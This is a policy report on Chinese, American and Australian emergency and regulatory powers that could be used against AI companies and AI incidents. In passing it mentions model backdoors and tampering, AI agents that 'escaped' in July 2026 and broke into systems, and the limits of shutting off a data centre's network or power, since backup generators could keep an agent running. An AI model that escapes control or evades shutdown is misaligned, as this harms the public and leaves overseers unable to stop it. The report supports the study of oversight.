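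In September 2025, TC260 issued the final guide for providers of generative AI services on classifying and handling incidents, from preparation to recovery. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, such as data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content security. Providers judge severity partly by business losses and the importance of the affected services and data. Zhang and colleagues add that the guide covers tampering with models and hidden backdoors, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

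The guide is not binding, but some reporting duties are. Under a separate plan for industry and information technology, companies that handle data must grade a data security incident as soon as they discover it (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2024). They must also tell the local regulator if they believe a "relatively large" incident may occur. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while the American AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. These rules apply to AI companies because they handle data or run networks, so an AI agent's misbehavior might go unreported if it caused no data or network incident.

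### Orders to AI services under ordinary rules

Most orders a Chinese regulator might give an AI company do not require an emergency. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register and pass a security assessment before launch, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already knows the main providers.

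| What officials can order or require | Legal basis | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a service | 2023 generative AI measures | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious |
| Explain training data and algorithms; give technical and data support | 2023 generative AI measures | An official inspection |
| Block a service from abroad | 2023 generative AI measures | The service breaks Chinese rules |
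| Remove an app from an app store | 2022 rules on mobile apps | The app breaks the law or the store's terms |
| Help police and state security agencies | Cybersecurity Law | A national security matter or criminal investigation |
| Restrict network communications in an area | Cybersecurity Law | A major public security incident, with the State Council's approval |

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep their logs for at least six months, so records should normally exist when investigators ask for them. But a log of network traffic may not show why an AI agent acted as it did.

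In 2026 the CAC and four other agencies added rules for services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. The agencies adopted them on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and require app stores to check the apps they carry.

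These rules deal with emergencies affecting individual users. Article 13 requires a provider to identify safety risks to its users promptly and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The provider must act without waiting for an order. The CAC's draft of December 2025 used the same triggers for suspension as the 2023 measures. The 2023 suspension power covers companion chatbots anyway, because they are also generative AI services.

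Regulators can suspend a service for violating the rules, but not solely because it is dangerous. In theory, a company that followed every rule could keep offering a model that had just become dangerous, and officials would need the Emergency Response Law to stop it. In practice, the rules ban content that harms national security or social stability, and these bans are broad enough that a regulator could probably find a violation quickly. The larger gap is that the 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered the prototype that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

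### A proposal to connect company plans to the state's

Chinese emergency management has four phases: preparation and prevention, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues argue that the government should use frontier safety policies in the first two phases. Under such a policy, a developer commits to particular safety measures if its models reach particular dangerous capabilities.

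A company would have to prepare:

- a list of capability thresholds, including several that its current model has not reached
- the safety measures it would take at each threshold
- a schedule of tests for those capabilities
- a contingency plan for emergencies

The proposal would add its requirements to China's existing registration process for AI models. Under a national standard from April 2025, a company that wants to offer a model to the public must keep documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and show that the model passes tests covering 31 risks. The proposal would add a safety policy to the required documents and catastrophic risks to the tests, perhaps using tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. According to the proposal, an earlier draft of the standard, from February 2024, mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological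 or chemical weapons.

Suppose a company's policy required it to restrict access to a model and tighten the security of its weights if a test showed that the model could help an amateur break into a power company's network. When a model crossed that threshold, no harm would have occurred, so officials would have little to grade under TC260's guide, which bases grades partly on losses. The threshold would connect more naturally to the warning system, which allows officials to act when an emergency becomes more likely. But someone would have to decide which test results justify which colour of warning, and the paper does not propose a scale.

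The paper's case for making such policies compulsory is persuasive, because voluntary promises have a poor record. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

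The authors acknowledge that their plan depends on good tests and honest companies, and would miss unforeseen dangers. Another weakness is that registration comes just before public release. A model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it, so the safety policy would have to apply from the start of training.

### What is known about use

There is no public record of a Chinese government activating an emergency plan, at any level, because of an AI incident. The closest episode involved OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. In March, the national cybersecurity response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

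Those restrictions applied to users, much as American agencies stopped using Claude after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Ordering the supplier to cut off access would have achieved little, since anyone can copy and run open-source software. Zhang and colleagues discuss the warnings at length but do not mention anyone activating an emergency plan.

Regulators use their ordinary powers far more freely than emergency powers. In June 2025 the CAC reported that it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. That month, several Chinese companies switched off their chatbots' photo recognition during the national university entrance exam to prevent cheating. Officials had published no order requiring this. The companies may have received private instructions or known what the government would want.

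No national exercise built around an AI emergency has become public. Under the national plan, agencies that write emergency plans must rehearse them regularly, so a cybersecurity exercise may well have included an AI system. In June 2026 the State Council issued a plan to modernise the emergency system by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes its tasks as workplace safety and disaster prevention, mitigation and relief.

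The lack of public activations is stronger evidence that China has not activated its emergency response system for a large AI incident than for a small one. The national plan normally requires a first press conference within 24 hours of a very serious incident, and users would notice if a popular chatbot closed. Officials could handle a smaller incident without announcing it, and outsiders would find no trace of an instruction given by telephone. Public sources cannot establish whether Chinese officials have privately ordered a developer to stop a test, hand over a model or lend computing capacity.

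## Emergency powers that have rarely or never been used

Chinese officials can start an emergency response without leaving much public evidence. A US president must publish a declaration of national emergency and name the laws it invokes, so researchers can roughly count how many emergency laws presidents have never used.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists 137 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares a national emergency, and another 13 that become available only when Congress declares one. Its summary of the current list does not give the share that has been used. The last full tally is in the center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, revised September 2019), which listed 136 powers. The center found no sign that anyone had ever invoked 67% of them, or about 91. If that share still holds, the federal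 government has used roughly 45 to 50 of today's 150 powers.

By 2019, officials had used only six of these emergency powers more than ten times. Presidents had cited IEEPA, the sanctions law, in 57 of the 62 emergencies they had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

### What the count measures

Many of the unused laws would be of little use in any crisis. One lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries, and another lets the Interior Secretary close Fort McHenry, a historic site in Baltimore. At least four are obsolete, including one about an island in the Panama Canal Zone, which the United States no longer controls. Others depend on conditions that rarely arise. One lets regulators suspend nuclear licences, but only if Congress declares a war or a national emergency, and Congress last declared war in 1942.

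The count can also miss uses that left no citation in Westlaw, the commercial legal database where the researchers searched for documents citing each law. They gave this warning about a law that makes some shipowners promise their vessels to the government in a crisis. Westlaw would probably contain lawsuits over those promises, but not every occasion when the government called on a ship.

Presidents are supposed to report to Congress every six months on what each emergency has cost. Elizabeth Goitein, who oversaw the Brennan Center's research, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the executive branch seemed to have stopped sending these reports more than 20 years earlier, except for emergencies based on IEEPA.

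The list also covers only powers that depend on a declared national emergency. The government's two main measures against Anthropic in 2026, the export control letter and the supply-chain designation, needed no declaration, so they would not add to the count. The Defense Department's routine priority ratings under the DPA would not either. The 67% figure therefore applies to only one set of standby laws. It cannot measure how often governments hold back when they should act, because that would also require a list of crises.

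It is better to look at occasions when governments might have used the emergency powers that could apply to AI, or to the networks and electricity it runs on.

| Power | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it could do to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: control of wire communications (section 706) | President | Up to six months after the war or threat of war ends | Cut a data centre's network links |
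| US: grid security emergency | President, then the Energy Secretary | 15 days, renewable | Cut a data centre's electricity supply |
| US: significant cyber incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | 120 days, renewable | Nothing compulsory |
| Australia: national emergency | Governor-General, on the prime minister's advice | Three months, renewable | Little directly |
| Australia: intervention in a hacked company | Home affairs minister, with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister | 20 days | Enter and alter its computer systems |

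### The president's power over communications

People can easily forget how a government has used a power. Franklin Roosevelt invoked section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 twice within three months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce wrote in *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025) that no president had ever invoked it.

The idea is older than the Act. Woodrow Wilson used a 1912 radio law to put every radio station under the Navy during the First World War, as *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch* recounts. Congress carried that power into the 1934 Act and added to it in 1942. The section, codified as section 606, now has different triggers for different kinds of communication:

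- During a war in which the United States is engaged, the president can order carriers, such as telephone companies, to give priority to communications that are essential to national defence.
- The president can close radio stations or let a government department use them after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, a public disaster, or some "other national emergency".
- The president can close or take control of wire communications only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

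Roosevelt's first order, *Prescribing Regulations Governing the Use, Control and Closing of Radio Stations* (Federal Register, 1941), came three days after Pearl Harbor and covered radio stations and the priority of messages. His second, *Executive Order 9089* (1942), extended the arrangement to wire facilities. Both orders gave the power to a board, which could act only where national security and the war effort required it. Otherwise, owners ran their stations as usual.

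Harry Truman relied on the radio power in December 1951, when he ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to plan how to silence radio stations during an attack, because enemy aircraft and missiles could navigate by their signals (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10312*). The order barred the FCC from controlling programmes or taking over stations. Truman based it on the national emergency he had proclaimed a year earlier, which he cited again when he seized the steel mills four months later. A president today might likewise rely on one of the dozens of emergencies still in force, so the legal condition for using the radio power is easy to meet.

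The wire power matters more for AI because data centres send and receive most of their data through cables. A Senate committee concluded in 2010 that the president could use section 706 to take over wire communications and "shut a network down" (quoted in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*). Jessica Rosenworcel, then at the FCC, cited the committee's report but noted that nobody had directly applied the section to the internet (Next TV, *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*).

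If a president wanted to stop an AI agent running in a data centre in Virginia, closing the cables would keep the agent from reaching anyone but leave it running. The radio provision, which covers some devices as well as stations, would not let the president stop the computation either. Computer chips give off weak radio waves at frequencies the law names, but a device counts only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and a rack of AI chips is not.

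Matthew Conaty warns in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law) that a president could use the section's priority power to slow down disfavoured platforms or the data centres behind them. But the power applies only to carriers, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt to regulate internet providers as carriers. The Institute for Law & AI places section 706 among the "somewhat less promising" laws for overseeing frontier AI, below the Defense Production Act and export controls.

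Section 706 does not count as a power that went unused despite being needed. In 2026 the president could arguably have proclaimed a state of war, since the United States was fighting Iran. But nobody responsible for handling the July escapes is known to have asked for a network closure, and Hugging Face had already expelled the intruders itself.

Congress has left the section in place despite political pressure to limit the power. Reason's *Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, Thomas Massie, Ron Wyden Join Forces To Unplug* reported that legislators from both parties, including Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden, introduced bills to repeal the section. A milder proposal, summarised in *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* from Rep. Eshoo's office, would make the government compensate providers and customers for any shutdown and have auditors examine every order.

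### Orders to protect the electricity grid

The Brennan Center's list includes a 1978 power to allocate coal to power plants during a severe fuel shortage, with no recorded use. In December 2015, Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. It lets the Energy Secretary order grid companies to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing, once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency is a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or is about to.

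An order could require a utility to disconnect a data centre, so this is one of the few American powers that might work as a shutdown order. It would still have to protect the grid. The most obvious case is an AI agent that is tampering with power companies' control systems, but even that might not qualify, because the law requires a "malicious act" and if a developer has lost control of its agent, perhaps nobody meant any harm. After a disconnection, the data centre's own generators could also keep the agent running.

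No president is known to have identified a grid security emergency. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. The physical attack was local, and the utility restored service within days. In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades reached Earth, and grid operators got through it without major blackouts. No one is known to have requested an order in either case, and an order would probably have added little.

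Energy Secretaries have used an older part of the same law much more often. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary order power plants to run after finding an emergency, such as an electricity shortage, without any finding by the president. The department issued such orders during the Texas freeze of February 2021, and since May 2025 the Trump administration has used the section repeatedly to stop ageing power plants from closing. Of the two emergency powers over the grid, officials have chosen the one that is easier to invoke, which also fit the problems they faced.

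### Declaring a significant cyber incident

Since November 2021 the Secretary of Homeland Security has been able to declare a "significant incident" when a cyberattack has happened or is imminent. The attack must be likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health, and the government's ordinary resources must be unlikely to be enough. The declaration lets the department coordinate help for the victims and opens a response fund, for which Congress set aside $100 million over five years, but it does not let officials give orders to anyone.

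No Secretary is known to have made such a declaration. The most likely occasion was the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Many hospitals, doctors and pharmacies could not collect payment for weeks. This clearly harmed the economy and probably public health, so the first condition was met. But the victims mostly needed money to pay their staff, and the fund was meant for technical response and recovery. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, advanced providers more than $3 billion, over 30 times what Congress had put in the fund. A declaration might have helped a little, but it could not have solved the cash shortage.

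The escapes of July 2026 were smaller, and Hugging Face had the skill to stop the attack on its own. A hospital system or small city that AI agents had broken into would be a better candidate, because it might lack the staff to recover.

### Australia's two emergency laws

Australia passed the National Emergency Declaration Act in December 2020, after the bushfires of the previous summer. Before a declaration is made, the prime minister must be satisfied that an emergency has caused, or is likely to cause, nationally significant harm. State governments normally request the declaration, but the prime minister can proceed without a request in some cases, such as when there is no time to get one. A declaration lets federal ministers waive paperwork and makes powers in other laws easier to use.

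Severe floods hit Queensland and New South Wales from late February 2022. On 9 March, more than a week after the town of Lismore flooded, Prime Minister Scott Morrison said he would recommend a national emergency declaration. Queensland's premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, objected that a declaration would have been more useful a week earlier and that her state no longer needed one. No declaration appears to have followed.

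The legal conditions were probably met, and residents complained bitterly that help was slow. But they were asking for helicopters, boats and soldiers, which the federal government could send without a declaration and eventually did. The unused power probably would not have reduced the harm much. The floods do show that a declaration does little good if leaders first discuss it after the water has peaked.

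The second law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, is closer to AI because it covers some data centres. Amendments in 2021 let the government respond to a serious cyberattack on essential services if the attack puts Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security at risk and no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The government can then demand information from the affected company or direct it to act. As a last resort, if the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, the government can send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to work on the company's systems.

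No minister is known to have ordered such an intervention. The first big test came in September and October 2022, when hackers stole the personal data of nearly 10 million customers from each of two companies, the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, wanted more power to deal with the consequences and later called the law "bloody useless". Intervening might have reduced the harm, but the legal conditions got in the way because they were written for attacks that stopped a service, and both companies kept operating. Parliament widened the power to give directions in 2024.

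An AI agent that quietly copied data from a hospital might have fallen outside the 2021 version of the law in the same way. If a government first tests its emergency law during a new kind of incident, it may find that the law covers only earlier kinds.

### Why governments hold back

Nearly all countries can declare an emergency. Goitein (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, counted at least 172 whose constitutions provide for emergency rule. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt assume that governments weigh the advantages and drawbacks of declaring one, which implies that they are more likely to do so when their constitution gives them a lot of extra power and requires few approvals.

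Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency advantages. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible reason was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The countries differ in many other ways, so the study can't prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, but it doesn't support the idea that more emergency power means a better response.

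The best-supported explanation for why governments leave emergency powers unused is that ordinary law is often enough. In Ginsburg and Versteeg's survey of the pandemic, more countries relied on legislation than declared a state of emergency. Britain did not use its Civil Contingencies Act because a public health law already let ministers close businesses. American energy officials already had section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. EU members can act under their own laws before activating common crisis rules. But this explanation fits AI badly, because little ordinary law covers it. In July 2026, the US administration could not point to a statute that clearly let it stop a dangerous test.

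Companies also cooperate, which removes much of the need for an order. Computing companies voluntarily lent their machines to Covid-19 researchers, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked. The Australian law bars the government from sending in its own experts if the company is willing and able to respond. But it is hard to tell whether companies cooperate willingly or out of fear. OpenAI complied under protest in the same month that Anthropic received a binding order. An unused power may still influence companies as a threat, and counting formal orders would miss that effect.

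Fear of the courts is probably not the main reason American presidents left most of their emergency powers unused for most of the twentieth century. Judges deferred heavily to presidents in emergencies during those years, so presidents had little reason to expect that a court would stop them. Conaty describes a 1919 case, *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, in which the Supreme Court treated the president's alleged misuse of a wartime power over telephone networks as beyond judicial review. During the Korean War, a court accepted "the existence of a national emergency" as a reason for the FCC to skip its usual public comment procedure. Truman did lose the steel seizure case, but he lost because no statute gave him the power he claimed.

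Courts may limit presidents' use of emergency powers more from now on. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation defends the recent rulings against broad emergency claims, including the 2026 tariff decision. It proposes "authority-matching", a rule under which courts would presume that a broad emergency statute does not grant a new power if a more specific law would ordinarily cover the action. This would push officials towards specific laws such as the Export Control Reform Act. The rule would matter less where no specific law exists, as with an order to stop a dangerous AI test.

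Emergency powers sometimes go unused because officials are unprepared. When Covid-19 arrived, hardly anyone in the American health department knew how to use the DPA. Powers that governments have prepared to use can also go unused. The American government planned for decades to use section 706 in a nuclear war, and the section's priority power appears consistently in White House emergency plans, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The war never came, so the plans were not used. For AI, the evidence points more towards unpreparedness. Britain's data centres have never practised a shutdown, and China has written emergency guides for AI companies but published no plan that defines a national AI emergency.

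The last explanation is that declaring an emergency hurts a leader politically. Goitein attributed the sparing use of most American emergency powers to a norm of presidential self-restraint, but conceded to the senators that this was "more of a description than an explanation". The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* lists public opinion as a restraint alongside Congress and the courts. Morrison's experience in Queensland fits this explanation, because the offer of a declaration drew attention to how late it was. Declaring an emergency over AI would also mean admitting that the technology is dangerous, which would be awkward for a president who has called such fears a hoax.

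### The opposite worry

Researchers who study American emergency powers mostly worry that presidents use them too much. Apart from IEEPA sanctions, presidents had declared only five national emergencies under the National Emergencies Act before 2019, all after sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2019 Trump declared one to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Goitein (2025) reports in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that he declared nine in eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Joe Biden's four years. Biden also tried to cancel student debt by stretching an emergency law, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

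U.S. law does little to stop a president from declaring an emergency. No statute defines the term, so a situation is essentially an emergency "if the president says it is", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* puts it. Presidents sometimes make little effort to show that a real emergency exists. When Barack Obama declared one over Venezuela in 2015 to impose sanctions, a senior aide said the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its national security, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*.

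In a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. The declarations may not cause all of the difference, because countries in trouble may be more likely both to declare emergencies and to lose their freedoms.

Presidents can revive a power that has gone unused for decades. They had invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars before Trump used it in 2025 to deport Venezuelans. Healy told the senators that nobody reading the Brennan Center's list in 2018 would have picked out the military construction and student loan laws that Trump and Biden later stretched. A president who wanted to control AI companies might likewise begin with a law that no lawyer has yet connected with AI.

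The same government can overuse some powers and neglect others. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because of the energy needed for new technology, when the United States was the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas. In July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems, he declared no emergency. The energy emergency supported policies he already favoured, while an AI emergency would have meant restraining an industry he had promised not to hinder. The president's preferences explain this pattern much better than the size of the danger does.

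The most popular reform in Congress would end any declared emergency after about 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it. Witnesses from the left and the right supported it at the 2024 hearing, though they disagreed about whether it should cover IEEPA. The reform would make declarations like the one for the border wall harder to sustain, but it would not have affected the order that took two Anthropic models offline, which needed no declaration and lasted 18 days.
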